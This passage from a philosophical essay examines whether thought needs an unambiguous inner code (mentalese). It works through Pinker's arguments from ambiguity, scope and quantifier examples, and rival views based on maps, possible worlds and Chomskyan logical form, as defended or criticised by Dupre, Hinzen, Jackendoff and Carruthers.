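3. So Ann has read ten thousand books.

Each premise is true on one way of counting, and the conclusion is false if it is about how many texts Ann has read. Someone whose only relevant symbol was BOOK, with nothing to keep track of its senses, could draw the conclusion without noticing anything wrong. People do make mistakes like this, but most can correct them just by thinking once someone asks whether any of the books are duplicates, because they also have the concept of a copy. The traveller cannot do the same for the two lakes until somebody tells him about the chemistry.

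## What structure an unambiguous mental representation needs

The inference about Ann and the ten thousand books went wrong because BOOK did not specify whether someone was counting volumes or texts. A mind that avoids such mistakes has to represent that distinction somewhere, and *The Language Instinct* is partly about what else it has to represent. Pinker identifies five ways in which English sentences lack the information a mechanical reasoner would need to draw correct conclusions, given that nobody inside the machine can read them intelligently.

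### Five problems with English

| Problem | Pinker's example | What an inner code would need |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Child's Stool Great for Use in Garden" | Several symbols where English has one word |
| Missing logical detail | Elephants live in Africa and have tusks | Marks of scope and of kind |
| Co-reference | "The tall blond man with one black shoe", then "the man", then "him" | A link between symbols for one person |
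| Dependence on the conversation | "Killed a policeman" and "killed the policeman" | Symbols that do not rely on what someone said earlier |
| Synonymy | "Sam sprayed paint onto the wall" and "Paint was sprayed onto the wall by Sam" | One form for all the paraphrases |

A mental representation can avoid the ambiguity of "stool" by using one symbol for the furniture and another for the faeces. Co-reference requires more than extra symbols. In Pinker's example, a speaker refers to someone as "the tall blond man with one black shoe", then as "the man", then as "him". He says the last two only save breath, and that something in the brain must treat all three expressions as referring to the same person.

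The policeman example comes from a newspaper story about a policeman's fourteen-year-old son who, after a telling-off over a bad grade, opened fire and killed "a policeman". If the reporter had written "the policeman", the boy would have killed his father. In logical notation the two stories are:

∃*x* ∃*y* ∃*z* (Policeman(*x*) ∧ Son(*y*, *x*) ∧ Policeman(*z*) ∧ Killed(*y*, *z*))

∃*x* ∃*y* (Policeman(*x*) ∧ Son(*y*, *x*) ∧ Killed(*y*, *x*))

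In the second formula, the repeated *x* means that the father is the victim. The first formula strictly allows *z* to be the father too, so a reasoner that understood the reporter would also need *z* ≠ *x*.

Pinker infers that mentalese lacks "a" and "the", and he thinks this makes it simpler than English. It also doesn't need information about how to pronounce or order words. The formulas partly support him. They contain no articles, but the quantifiers and the repeated variable serve the same purpose. They also don't follow English word order, but the order of the variables in Killed(*y*, *x*) still matters, because reversing them makes the father the killer. Pinker allows for this, since his mentalese includes arrangements of symbols that show who did what to whom.

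He is less convincing about "I", "here" and "now", which he groups with the articles. Perry described a professor who knows all along that a meeting starts at noon but gets up only on realising that it starts now. No name for the time would have made the professor get up without the thought that the time had come, so an inner code seems to need a counterpart of "now". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describe a possible mentalese symbol for "here" that always refers to wherever the thinker is. Such a symbol is not explicit, because its reference changes as the thinker moves, so the first premise needs an exception for it.

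Synonymy is a different sort of problem, because a reasoner that misses it fails to draw true conclusions but does not draw false ones. From any of four sentences about Sam and the paint, people can conclude that the wall has paint on it. Pinker suggests that they store something like this:

(Sam spray paint*ᵢ*) cause (paint*ᵢ* go to (on wall))

The subscript shows that the paint Sam sprayed is the paint that ended up on the wall. If ten conclusions follow from each of the four sentences, a reasoner that works on the sentences directly needs forty rules. One that first translates them into a common form needs four translation rules and ten inference rules, or fourteen in total. That is a good reason for an engineer to prefer a common form, but it doesn't prove that brains have one. Storing all the sentences in the same form may also lose differences in meaning. To many English speakers, "Sam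 sprayed the wall with paint" suggests that the paint covered the wall, but "Sam sprayed paint onto the wall" does not.

### Ralph's tusks

McDermott's example of missing logical detail consists of three sentences:

1. Ralph is an elephant.
2. Elephants live in Africa.
3. Elephants have tusks.

A device like the one that handled the Barclays example, with small changes for the grammar, will derive that Ralph lives in Africa and that Ralph has tusks. Both conclusions sound fine, but a human reader also knows that Ralph lives in the same Africa as the other elephants and has his own tusks. Nothing in sentences 2 and 3 marks that difference, which causes a problem when the device also has to represent a second elephant, Clara.

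Suppose that the device follows the English closely and treats "Africa" and "tusks" as two names, *a* and *t*:

∀*x* (Elephant(*x*) → LivesIn(*x*, *a*))

∀*x* (Elephant(*x*) → Has(*x*, *t*))

With *r* for Ralph and *c* for Clara, it derives LivesIn(*r*, *a*), LivesIn(*c*, *a*), Has(*r*, *t*) and Has(*c*, *t*). Logic then allows it to replace a name with "there is something":

∃*y* (LivesIn(*r*, *y*) ∧ LivesIn(*c*, *y*))

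∃*y* (Has(*r*, *y*) ∧ Has(*c*, *y*))

The first conclusion is right because both elephants live in the same place. The second is wrong because it implies that they share one set of tusks. If poachers cut off Ralph's tusks, the device will conclude that Clara has lost hers too.

More knowledge would not help. Suppose we tell the device, correctly, that no two animals have the same tusks. It already represents both Ralph and Clara as having *t*, so it will infer that *r* = *c*, meaning that Ralph is Clara.

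What the device needs is a different form for the sentence about tusks:

∀*x* (Elephant(*x*) → ∃*y* (Tusks(*y*) ∧ Has(*x*, *y*)))

From this form the device can infer that Ralph has some tusks and that Clara has some tusks, but not that they have the same ones. If it is then given the fact that no two animals share tusks, it will correctly infer that Ralph's are not Clara's. But if it used this form for both sentences, it could infer that Ralph lives somewhere and that Clara lives somewhere, and no longer that they live in the same place. So it needs two forms where English has one. The forms differ in scope, because "every elephant" governs the tusks in the corrected formula, while a name such as *a* stands for the same thing whatever governs it.

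English can also mark the difference, as in "Each elephant has its own tusks". So the example shows only that a reasoner that uses only the shape of sentences could not have "Elephants have tusks" as its mental representation.

The corrected formula isn't quite right either. Many elephants in India never grow tusks. People know this and still accept "Elephants have tusks", because the sentence allows exceptions, but ∀ does not. If Ralph has no tusks, the device will draw a false conclusion from a sentence that people accept. The University of Rochester's *Supplementary Notes on Ch. 2 of McDermott* point out that standard predicate logic also cannot express some quantifiers of ordinary language, such as "most". The notes add a quantifier that specifies the kind of thing it ranges over, so that "most people love Juliet" becomes a claim about most *x* among people. Mentalese would need at least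 this addition to standard predicate logic.

### Four conclusions of different strength

Pinker argues from his five problems to a universal inner code in about a page. His argument includes several weaker conclusions, which need different support.

| Conclusion | What it needs besides ambiguous English sentences |
|---|---|
| Thoughts are not strings of words | The thinker has one reading in mind and not the other |
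| Different readings have different vehicles | The difference lies in the symbol, not elsewhere in the mind |
| The vehicles have parts | Thoughts stand in relations that shared parts explain and separate symbols do not |
| Everybody has the same code | Evidence about different people |

The conclusion that a thought is not just a string of English words needs little argument, as the headline about the drunk showed. That conclusion is compatible with thinking in English words plus something that settles their meaning. Pylyshyn, in *What has language to do with perception?*, holds that the vehicle of thought needs concepts and not words, which fits this weakest conclusion. He also holds that the vehicle consists of formal symbolic expressions, and that claim needs much more argument.

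The first premise implies that different readings have different mental vehicles, but the arguments for it leave open the possibility that a label on an English word is enough to distinguish them.

Even if each reading of an ambiguous sentence has its own mental representation, those representations need not have parts. Fodor wrote in 1987 that nearly everyone agrees that what a person believes is complex when the person believes two things joined by "and". His own claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that the mental state is complex as well. When someone intends to do two things, their inner sentence has a part of the same type that would be present if they intended only one of them. The numbers on the photographer's prints had complex contents but no parts of this kind.

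### From scope to parts

The best reason to think that the vehicles have parts comes from scope. Consider again the thought that there is one book that every student read, and the thought that every student read some book or other. Both involve students, books, reading, "every" and "a". They differ only in what governs what, and the thought about the one book entails the other. The reasoning is short:

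1. There is a book that every student read. Call it *b*.
2. Take any student you like. That student read *b*.
3. So that student read some book.
4. Nothing in steps 2 and 3 depended on which student it was, so every student read some book.

The reverse inference fails, as it does when three students read *Emma*, *Dracula* and *Ulysses*.

If the two thoughts had simple vehicles, S₁ and S₂, with no parts, the vehicles would still distinguish the two readings, and a mind could store a rule for inferring S₂ from S₁. But it would need another rule for the nurses who all met one patient and another for the dogs that all chased one cat. A hundred nouns and a hundred verbs would require 100 × 100 × 100 rules, or a million. People don't learn these rules one at a time, since anyone who follows the argument about the book can see at once that if there is a lighthouse keeper whom every piano tuner distrusts,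 then every piano tuner distrusts some lighthouse keeper.

If the vehicles have parts, one rule covers every case. For any *A*, *B* and *R*, from

∃*y* (*B*(*y*) ∧ ∀*x* (*A*(*x*) → *R*(*x*, *y*)))

infer

∀*x* (*A*(*x*) → ∃*y* (*B*(*y*) ∧ *R*(*x*, *y*))).

In other words, moving "a" from outside "every" to inside it never leads from truth to falsehood. The same principle works for longer thoughts. "Every student told a teacher about a book" could go with any of four:

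- There is one teacher and one book such that every student told that teacher about that book.
- There is one teacher whom every student told about some book or other.
- There is one book that every student told some teacher or other about.
- Every student told some teacher or other about some book or other.

The thought about one teacher and one book entails the other three. The thought about one teacher and the thought about one book each entail the last, but neither entails the other. A structured code produces this whole pattern by moving one "a" at a time. With unstructured symbols, we would have to stipulate the pattern, and then stipulate it again for the nurses.

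This argument does not depend on whether English is ambiguous. Pietroski and Hornstein may be right that "Every student read a book" has only the weaker meaning, but people can still think that there was one book they all read and see what follows from it. Ambiguity draws attention to pairs of thoughts with the same ingredients, but the inferences between those thoughts support the claim about parts, so scope is better evidence of parts than words like "bat" are.

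The argument from ambiguity also supports particular kinds of structure. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists six properties that Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum proposed in 2023 as typical of a language of thought. The inference about the book gives some support to four of them: separate constituents, constituents that stay the same when their role changes, predicates that apply to arguments, and logical operators. It is also an example of a fifth, automatic inference that follows the structure of thoughts. It has no bearing on the sixth, abstract content, because it would work the same way with pebbles in place of students. On this proposal the properties tend to occur together but don't have to, so evidence for some of them is not proof of the rest.

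### Maps and pictures

The parts of an unambiguous mental representation need not be words. The philosopher David Armstrong, and later David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, proposed that beliefs are relations to mental maps. A map has parts whose arrangement matters, and it can separate some meanings that an English sentence leaves ambiguous. For "Put the keys in the basket on the floor", one map shows the keys in a basket and an arrow to the floor, while another shows the basket on the floor and an arrow into it. The maps need no further structure to distinguish these readings, so ambiguities of grouping do not by themselves favour a language over a map.

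Scope is harder for maps to represent. Suppose a chart shows three students and three books, with a line from each student to every book he or she read. If each student read at least one book, each can have read any of seven combinations, so there are 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 possible charts. On 169 of these, some book has a line from all three students. Someone who thinks that each student read at least one book, without any idea which, cannot have just one of these charts in mind, because each chart shows exactly who read what. The thought amounts to all 343 charts joined by "or". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, joining two maps with "or" does not produce a map, and neither does putting "not" in front of one.

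A defender of maps could say that a mind might join whole maps with logical operators, a possibility the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions. Or the maps could include a special mark for "some book or other", with a way to show whether it is the same book for everybody. In the 1890s the logician Charles Peirce devised diagrams of this kind, in which nested closed curves show scope. But these proposals give the map the feature that the scope argument requires. The argument still supports the claim that thoughts about "every" and "some" have separable parts and some means of showing scope, whether the parts are arranged in a line or across a surface.

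Wittgenstein remarked that a picture of a man climbing a hill looks just like a picture of a man sliding backwards down it. Fodor used the example in 1975 to argue that a picture is not true or false until it comes with a description, such as that the man is climbing. On this argument, a mental picture alone cannot be what a person believes, because beliefs are true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers now dispute the claim that pictures have no truth values of their own. Experiments on whether people can reinterpret their mental images are also relevant to the example.

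Fodor's argument has the same structure as Pinker's argument about headlines, in that the picture fits two thoughts and the thinker has only one. The same reply is therefore available. Someone who thinks in pictures may have an interpretation attached to each one, just as someone who thinks in English may have an annotation attached to each word, and it would be inconsistent to allow one but not the other. The example of the man on the hill shows that there must be something besides the picture, but it doesn't show that the picture has no place in the thought. Fodor himself accepted that images could play a role alongside mentalese.

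In thoughts about scope, the interpretation attached to a picture would have to supply most of the structure. In the phrase "a red dog", the word "red" is a separate piece, and removing it leaves "a dog". Nobody can remove the redness from a picture of a red dog in that way, because the same patch of the picture shows both the colour and the dog. The rule about "every" and "a" relies on pieces that can move while everything else stays in place, so the interpretation must supply those pieces if the picture cannot.

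### Roles and possibilities

Another rival view holds that both readings share one inner sentence and differ only in how the mind uses it. This works tolerably well for "bank", where the sentence leads either to thoughts about money or to thoughts about rivers. For scope ambiguities such as "Every student read a book", the two uses would have to differ in the same way whatever the nouns were. That regularity needs a cause, most obviously a mechanism that responds to some mark of whether "every" governs "a" or the reverse. If the mark is only the order in which the mind processes the two words, the mind has to store that order, because people reason later from what they have heard. Someone who hears on Monday that the whole class read the same book can work out on Friday that one copy would have been enough if they had taken turns. An order stored that long is hard to distinguish from part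 of the stored thought.

The most thorough alternative comes from Robert Stalnaker, who argued in *Inquiry* (1984) that an account of belief does not need sentences in the head. On his view, the content of a belief is the set of possible situations in which it is true. Having the belief is, roughly, being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the actual situation were in that set. In the example of the charts, the belief that every student read something is a set of 343 possibilities, and the belief that there was one book they all read is a set of 169. The larger set contains the smaller one, so anyone whose beliefs limit the possibilities to the 169 has also limited them to the 343. The inference therefore needs neither a rule nor a representation with parts. Stalnaker's account also removes Pinker's fifth problem, because paraphrases that are true in the same situations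 have the same content.

The account credits people with too many beliefs. If to believe something is just to rule out possibilities, then anyone who believes one thing already believes everything that follows from it, however long the proof. Every truth of mathematics is true in all possible situations, so on this account all such truths have the same content, and a child who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 knows Fermat's Last Theorem. Stalnaker suggests in reply that ignorance of mathematics is really ignorance of what particular sentences express, and that a person's beliefs may sit in separate compartments that are not always brought together. The first reply brings linguistic vehicles back in, although they may be sentences of a public language.

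Stalnaker and Fodor also disagree less than it seems. A set of possibilities has no grammar, but the brain state that relates someone to that set might have one. Storing a formula is a compact way for a finite brain to be ready to act appropriately in any of 343 situations, most of which it has never considered. Stalnaker's view does show that the entailment alone does not prove that vehicles have parts. The evidence for parts has to come from how people reason. They extend a pattern to new cases at once, find some inferences harder than others, and sometimes fail to see what follows from what they believe.

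### One code or many

The argument so far doesn't require two people to have the same inner code. Even if inner codes had to be as similar as Pinker thinks, they could share a structure and still be different codes. For example, "(2 + 3) × 4" can also be written "× + 2 3 4", with each operation before the numbers it applies to and no brackets. Both are unambiguous, and both equal 20. If English speakers thought in one such notation and Apache speakers in another, they would reason equally well, and Pinker's five problems would not distinguish between the notations.

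Pinker's other evidence for an inner code that doesn't come from any public language includes people who grew up without language and can still solve problems, such as repairing a broken lock. *Pinker on the thinker* replies that this may be evidence of visual imagery and not of mentalese, and adds that nobody infers from the complex things spiders build that they think in "spiderese". The reply seems fair about the locks, since a picture of the mechanism might be enough to mend one, but it would not apply to a person without language who showed a grasp of "every" and "some".

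Defenders of the hypothesis have become less committed to a single language of thought. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers now ask how many there are. A grey parrot may reason in one and a one-year-old child in another, and an adult's visual system may use yet another, with its own simple symbols and rules.

The University of Rochester notes contain a better argument for a common human code. They were written against McDermott, who invented Ralph but later came to the opposite view, that there is no general language of the mind, only a large collection of specialised abilities. According to the notes, all human languages have names, predicates, words like "and", "not" and "if", quantifiers, a way to say that one thing is identical to another, and ways to turn a whole sentence into something one can talk about. The simplest explanation, on this view, is that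 every human brain has the same resources. But languages would have the same features in common if people shared a capacity for grammar instead, and if the brackets, links and marks of scope that Pinker assigns to mentalese were already in the unpronounced structure of English sentences.

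## Whether grammar already supplies the unambiguous form

If English grammar already includes the brackets and marks of scope, English speakers might be thinking in English after all. The philosopher Gilbert Harman proposed in *Thought* (1973) that people think in sentences of their own language together with the grammatical analysis of those sentences. On this view, a woman who thinks that she put the keys in the basket on the floor has in mind both the words and one way of grouping them, while a hearer gets only the words, which are ambiguous. The fact that the same words can express two thoughts therefore does not show that either thought is in a separate language.

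Harman also disagreed with Fodor about what people learn when they learn a language. On Fodor's view, a child who learns English learns to translate between English sentences and an inner code. Harman, in *Language, thought, and communication*, holds instead that English becomes part of the system the child thinks with. On this view, infants can think before they learn English, because there must already be a system for English to become part of.

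Hauser's *Natural language and thought* also concludes that people think in public languages, partly on grounds of method. Everyone agrees that public languages exist, so researchers should find out whether people can think in them before assuming that another language exists. Dupre replies that simplicity settles the question only if the simpler theory explains everything the other does, so grammatical analysis would have to supply whatever mentalese was supposed to supply.

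### Language as a state of one person's mind

Most linguists who think that grammar can supply the unambiguous form follow Chomsky in distinguishing two senses of "language". An E-language is an external, shared set of expressions paired with meanings, which a community maintains by convention. An I-language is the system in one person's mind that builds complex expressions out of simpler ones. Two people could share an E-language and have different I-languages, just as two calculators can give the same answers by different methods.

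The I-language builds structures, and other parts of the mind turn these structures into speech, writing or signs. Linguists call this second step externalisation. It involves putting the words in an order and leaving some of them silent. In "What did Harry buy?", for example, "what" comes first but asks about the thing bought, so many linguists suppose that the underlying structure contains the word twice:

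[what] did Harry buy [what]

English speakers pronounce the first copy of the question word. Mandarin speakers put it after the verb, and on one analysis they are pronouncing the second copy in the same structure.

Structure of this kind can also show scope. According to an analysis that the linguist Robert May developed in 1985, phrases such as "every student" and "a book" move silently to the front of the sentence. The phrase that ends up further to the left governs the other. With *t* for the place each phrase has left, the two logical forms of "Every student read a book" are:

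[every student]₁ [a book]₂ [*t*₁ read *t*₂]

[a book]₂ [every student]₁ [*t*₁ read *t*₂]

These correspond to the formula beginning with ∀ and the formula beginning with ∃. They also have separable parts, so a mechanical reasoner could use a single rule to derive the weaker thought from the thought about one shared book, as it could in mentalese.

A critic may say that this gives up the view it is meant to defend, because a state of one person's mind is not a public language. That is true, and Fodor was right if he meant only that nobody thinks in a public language. But Dupre argues that the remaining question is more than a choice of words. If Fodor is right, someone who understands a sentence builds one structure in the language system and another in mentalese, whereas they build only one if language and thought are the same system.

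### Four replies to the argument from ambiguity

Dupre uses the name "Identification Hypothesis" for the proposal that there is one system. The hypothesis covers thoughts such as beliefs, which a person can combine with any number of other beliefs in reasoning. It does not cover the representations people use to see or to move their limbs. Dupre then considers four ways a sentence seems to contain less than the thought it expresses.

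Ambiguities of grouping are the easiest to deal with. The I-language builds two structures for the sentence about the keys:

put [the keys in the basket] [on the floor]

put [the keys] [in the basket on the floor]

Speakers don't pronounce brackets, so the two structures sound the same. Few linguists would dispute that the ambiguity arises in externalisation. Chomsky explained "Flying planes can be dangerous" in a similar way in 1965. Even a sentence with ten added phrases and 58,786 readings causes no trouble, because the rules that allow each reading also build a separate structure for it.

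"The dictator's behavior was sanctioned by the government" can mean that the government approved of the behaviour or that it imposed a penalty. The grouping is the same on both readings. Dupre answers that the mental lexicon contains two words that happen to sound the same, and he treats the name "Paderewski" in Kripke's puzzle the same way. This removes the ambiguity, but grammar contributes much less to the solution than it did with the keys. Both words are verbs that take an object, and they sound alike, so only their meanings distinguish them. A defender of mentalese will say that each word is linked to a different concept and that the concepts are what resolve the ambiguity.

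"She loved him, and he her" has no spoken verb in its second half. According to most generative linguists, the underlying structure is "She loved him, and he loved her", and speakers leave the second "loved" silent. This explains why the sentence can't mean that he hated her, since the silent verb has to be a copy of one already in the sentence. Culicover and Jackendoff have disputed this account, but if it is correct, every part of the thought has a matching part in the sentence.

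Pronouns are harder, because "He stole them from her" can be about different people on different occasions, and nobody has a separate entry in the mental lexicon for every man "he" might refer to. Dupre replies that the hypothesis identifies token thoughts with token sentences. Each token of "he" has a fixed reference even though the type does not, and the meaning of a token sentence depends on the meanings of its token parts. Dupre deals with polysemy in the same way. The token of "chicken" in "I don't think you should feed the chicken lamb" refers to a live bird, while the token in "I don't think you should feed the lamb chicken" refers to food.

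This reply defends thinking in language by giving up the first premise of the argument from explicitness, which requires a symbol to have the same content every time. It therefore faces the problem of the mechanical reasoner. Suppose that Ann looks at one man and thinks, "He is a thief", then looks at another and thinks, "He is a doctor". A device that responded only to the shape of the words would conclude that somebody is both a thief and a doctor. Grammarians put indices on pronouns, writing *he*₁ and *he*₂, to show whether two pronouns in one sentence stand for the same person. But Ann may have had these thoughts a week apart, and the grammar of one sentence doesn't connect its pronouns to those in a sentence she thought a week earlier, so something else in her mind has to keep track of which man each pronoun stands for.

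People also speak different languages but seem to have much the same thoughts. Dupre suggests that all humans may share one I-language apart from its vocabulary, so that English and Mandarin differ only in how they externalise it, as in the analysis of "What did Harry buy?" Children would then need to learn only the words and how to externalise the structures. Because the language system would be innate, this would also meet Fodor's objection that nobody could learn the language they think in. Dupre admits that most generative linguists still trace some differences between languages to grammar itself. If they are right, English and Mandarin speakers might have the same thought in slightly different vehicles, which would be a weaker form of the hypothesis.

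### Does grammar make thoughts possible?

Chomsky's position on whether I-language is the language of thought has varied. Dupre quotes him as writing in 2007 that the arguments for a further language of thought "do not seem to be compelling". In a 2015 book he declined to go as far as the nineteenth-century linguist Wilhelm von Humboldt in identifying language with thought, but he also described I-language as providing an underlying language of thought. On either position, his view that ambiguity makes language badly designed for communication fits a system that builds thoughts first and pronounces them afterwards.

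Chomsky's usual account places an interface between I-language and systems of thought. In *What Is Un-Cartesian Linguistics?*, Hinzen (2014) wants to remove the interface. On the view Hinzen calls Cartesian, thought already exists and language mirrors it more or less well. Hinzen claims instead that grammar produces the kind of thought that only humans have, although animals may think in other ways.

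Hinzen argues that knowing the word "dog" involves general knowledge of dogs, for example that they bark, but that a speaker can use the word to pick out a particular dog or to make a true or false claim only when it is part of a grammatical structure. In "This is a dog", the speaker predicates being a dog of something. That relation isn't the meaning of the word "is", because it also holds between "this" and "a dog" in "I consider this a dog", which has no "is". Hinzen concludes that, given words and grammatical relations, it is unclear what a separate level of thought would add.

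A person with aphasia may have intact thoughts and be unable to put them into words. But *Hinzen comments* (2020) points out that if grammar constitutes thought, disorders of thought itself should show up as specifically grammatical symptoms. Dupre reports that Hinzen has found support for this prediction in autism and schizophrenia, where thought and language break down together. The correlation alone would not show that grammar constitutes thought, because people whose thoughts were disordered in mentalese would presumably also produce disordered sentences.

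Dupre argues in more detail that possible thoughts match possible sentences, using an example from John Collins. "Anton broke the bed" and "Anton made the bed" are both grammatical. "The bed broke" is grammatical too, but "The bed made" is not, and Dupre finds that it doesn't express a complete thought either. It is unclear whether it would mean that somebody made the bed or that the bed made itself. Facts about beds don't explain the difference, because a bed needs a cause both to break and to become made.

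The grammatical explanation is that "break" requires only the thing that breaks, while the person who breaks it is optional. "Make" requires both a maker and a thing made. In "The bed broke", the bed starts out as the object of the verb and moves to the front, and every required role is filled. In "The bed made", the bed would have to be both the maker and the thing made, but the grammar allows a phrase only one role. Dupre argues that if people thought in a separate code, we might expect them to have a good thought here and merely lack a grammatical way to say it.

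The string "The bed made" is ungrammatical, but anyone can think that the bed got made. A believer in mentalese can also explain why the string fails. If hearers use grammar to work out which thought a speaker means, a string with conflicting grammatical cues will leave them without a thought. To show that grammar limits thought itself, we would need a thought that nobody can have because no grammatical sentence expresses it, and it is hard to see how anyone could describe an example.

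Dupre also considers the opposite explanation, that the concept of making requires a maker and the grammar merely reflects this. Dupre prefers the grammatical explanation because the Italian particle *ci* seems to occur only with verbs of the same class as "break". This is evidence that grammar distinguishes the two classes, but not that the distinction began in grammar rather than in the concepts.

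### Understanding what grammar rules out

Dupre raises a new objection to the Identification Hypothesis. If people can understand a sentence that their I-language cannot build, they have a thought without a grammatical vehicle. Simple mistakes are not a serious problem for the hypothesis, because someone who hears "The child seems sleeping" probably repairs it to "The child seems to be sleeping" and understands that. If hearers always had to make such repairs, that would even support the hypothesis, because people with a separate inner code could sometimes understand the sentence without repairing it.

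"Ivan sneezed his tooth across the table" is more difficult. "Sneeze" doesn't normally take an object, and nobody accepts "Ivan sneezed Siobhan", but everybody knows what happened to the tooth. Another example concerns scope:

This is the department which employs a teacher who speaks every language.

Dupre hears two readings of a sentence in which a department employs "a teacher who speaks every language". Either one teacher speaks all the languages, or for each language the department has some teacher who speaks it. The silent movement that May described could produce the second reading only if "every language" moved out of the clause "who speaks every language" to the left of "a teacher". But linguists think the grammar does not allow phrases to move out of such clauses, which is how they explain why "Which language did the department employ a teacher who speaks?" is ungrammatical.

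Dupre describes four ways to defend the hypothesis:

| Defence | How people understand the sentence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual pronunciation | The sentence about the tooth is a way of pronouncing "Ivan sneezed and thereby caused his tooth to move across the table" | Why can't anyone say "Ivan sneezed violently his tooth across the table"? |
| Repair | Hearers convert the sentence into a grammatical one | The same question arises |
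| Another kind of thought | Hearers understand it without grammar, perhaps somewhat as animals think | Representations unlike language seem bad at "every" and "a" |
| A defective structure | The I-language builds the structure but marks it as faulty | The grammar is supposed never to build the reading with many teachers at all |

Dupre thinks that unusual pronunciation and repair are the best options, but both risk predicting readings that sentences don't have. For example, a repair that allowed "every language" to leave its clause might also let "every philosopher" move to the front in "It was a man who told me that every philosopher loves Frege". The sentence would then have a reading on which a different man might have told the speaker about each philosopher, but it has no such reading.

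The example about the teachers is slightly marginal, and Dupre does not want to rest too much on it. But if the second reading is real, it is a problem for anyone who relies on logical form to represent scope, because people would be having a thought involving "every" and "a" that no logical form expressed. The problem would disappear if silent movement followed looser rules than the movement of question words, so the objection depends on the theory of grammar that forbids the movement.

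### What logical form leaves open

Even if grammar distinguishes every reading that comes from grouping or scope, a logical form may still not be explicit. "John's car is empty" has a single structure, in which "John" is the possessor of "car", whether John owns the car or designed it. "John is ready" has the same structure whether he is ready for a lecture or for a birth. "Green" has the same lexical entry whether it describes painted leaves or fresh ones.

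Hinzen, in *Nothing is Hidden*, denies that anything is missing. On this view, the grammar of "John's book" specifies a relation of possession, and the thought a speaker expresses with it need not be more specific, though the speaker may have background assumptions about what the relation is. Hinzen argues that adding the supposedly missing part produces a different thought. "John has three children", "John has at least three children" and "John has exactly three children" are three different claims. Dupre reports that Hinzen also holds that someone in London who thinks that it is raining has a different thought from someone who thinks that it is raining in London. This seems right, because someone who has got off at the wrong station can think that it is raining without thinking that it is raining in London.

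Hinzen therefore sees no need for the hidden variables of Stanley and Szabó. Grammarians accept silent elements when they have grammatical evidence for them. In "John wants to win the race", the silent subject of "win" has to refer to John, while in "I wonder who John wants to win the race" the winner need not be John. General principles of grammar explain this difference. Hinzen finds no comparable evidence for a silent element for the location in "It is raining".

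But his claim is about what grammar contributes, and he allows context to affect the meanings of words. The problems with "ready" and "green" come from the words themselves, so the example of the painted leaves falls outside the part of meaning that he says grammar determines.

"John's car" is a better test because the relation there is grammatical. Suppose John designs cars, and his assistant knows that the car John owns is empty and the one he designed is full of journalists. If the vehicles of these thoughts were just "John's car is empty" and "John's car is not empty", they would contradict each other. The assistant is not confused, so something must distinguish the two cars in his reasoning. If Hinzen's background assumptions distinguish them, those assumptions have to stay attached to the sentences in every inference, and the assistant is thinking with more than grammatical structure.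 The assistant could instead think "the car that John owns", but then we have to give up the claim that "John's car" was already complete.

Some linguists who share Chomsky's approach expect gaps of this kind. Pietroski (2005) argues that a theory of meaning is a theory of understanding, and that we should not expect meaning to be closely tied to truth. On this view, a person could understand a sentence perfectly even if its logical form does not determine the conditions under which it is true. This view fits "John is ready" well, but it weakens the case that logical form is the vehicle of beliefs, since beliefs are supposed to be true or false.

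Levinson has argued for separating semantic representations, which contain what words and grammar encode, from conceptual representations, which people use in thinking and remembering. One of his reasons is that the reference of words such as "tomorrow" depends on when they are spoken. If a plumber tells Ann on Monday, "I'm coming tomorrow", and she remembers the sentence unchanged, on Tuesday she will expect him on Wednesday. Another reason is that words are often more general than the thoughts people use them to convey, so the hearer has to infer details that the semantic representation lacks. The plumber example shows that understanding and remembering a sentence requires more than keeping its logical form, but it does not rule out thinking in English, because Ann could store "The plumber is coming on Tuesday".

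Jackendoff draws the line somewhere else. He treats the meaning of a sentence as a conceptual structure, so he does not need a separate semantic level, but he thinks that conceptual structure contains parts with no counterpart in grammar. The waxwork of Ringo is an example. Culicover and Jackendoff's "statue rule", which Vicente and Martínez-Manrique quote, allows a noun phrase that normally stands for *X* to stand for:

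PHYSICAL REPRESENTATION (*X*)

In grammar, "Ringo" is the same noun phrase whether it refers to the drummer or to the wax figure. The rule can also apply to its own result. If Ann photographs all the waxworks and says that Ringo came out best, she is talking about a representation of a representation of the drummer:

PHYSICAL REPRESENTATION (PHYSICAL REPRESENTATION (Ringo))

Listing extra meanings in the lexicon would not be enough, because the rule works for any noun phrase, including ones that nobody has used before. Dupre could say that this token of "Ringo" refers to a photograph of a statue, but that would not explain why every name can be used this way. The regularity suggests that the thought has a part that expresses the relation of representing, just as the regular inferences about "every" and "a" suggest that thoughts have parts for scope. Someone who believes that people think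 in their I-language would need independent evidence that the grammar contains a silent "statue of", the kind of evidence that Hinzen demands from believers in hidden variables.

According to Vicente and Martínez-Manrique, Fodor allowed in 1998 that people might be able to think in an unambiguous version of English, roughly in formulas of logical form. But he added that people would not find such formulas by introspection.

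### The words people notice in their heads

Carruthers's early case for thinking in language started from introspection: people often seem to think in words, and he argued that we should accept this appearance unless we have a reason not to. *The involvement of language in conscious thinking*, a chapter of his 1996 book, describes how this might work. Imagining a sound uses some of the same mental machinery as hearing one. A person who consciously thinks that the world is getting warmer imagines the sentence "The world is getting warmer", and short-term memory keeps a record of it. The person can then think about that thought by imagining another sentence, such as "That thought may have been too hasty".

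Imagining the sound of a sentence would not be enough for thought, because someone who has listened to a lot of French without learning it might imagine a French sentence and think nothing by it. Carruthers held that people who understand the language imagine the sentence with its grammatical structure and meaning, just as they hear spoken sentences as already meaning something. This resembles Harman's sentences with their analysis. The imagined sentence must also play the right role in the person's thinking, since someone can imagine a squeaky voice saying "Grass is purple" without believing it. Carruthers admitted that he did not know what makes one imagined sentence a judgement and another a fantasy.

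Vicente and Martínez-Manrique accept introspection for the sake of argument but think Carruthers has misdescribed what it reveals, because except when reading or writing, people mostly notice a few words rather than whole, explicit sentences. They find the broken inner monologues of twentieth-century novels truer to life than the full sentences of nineteenth-century ones. They also cite William Frawley's research, which found that the speech people use to instruct themselves has more infinitives than ordinary speech and drops many of the small grammatical words.

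Carruthers (2002) suggests a way to defend the claim that the thinking is in language. The complete thought could be an unconscious logical form, a full sentence of which only some words reach consciousness as imagined sound. Linguists who analyse ellipsis as silent structure take a similar view of speech, and Hinzen cites work arguing that even the answer "Yes" has a complex structure.

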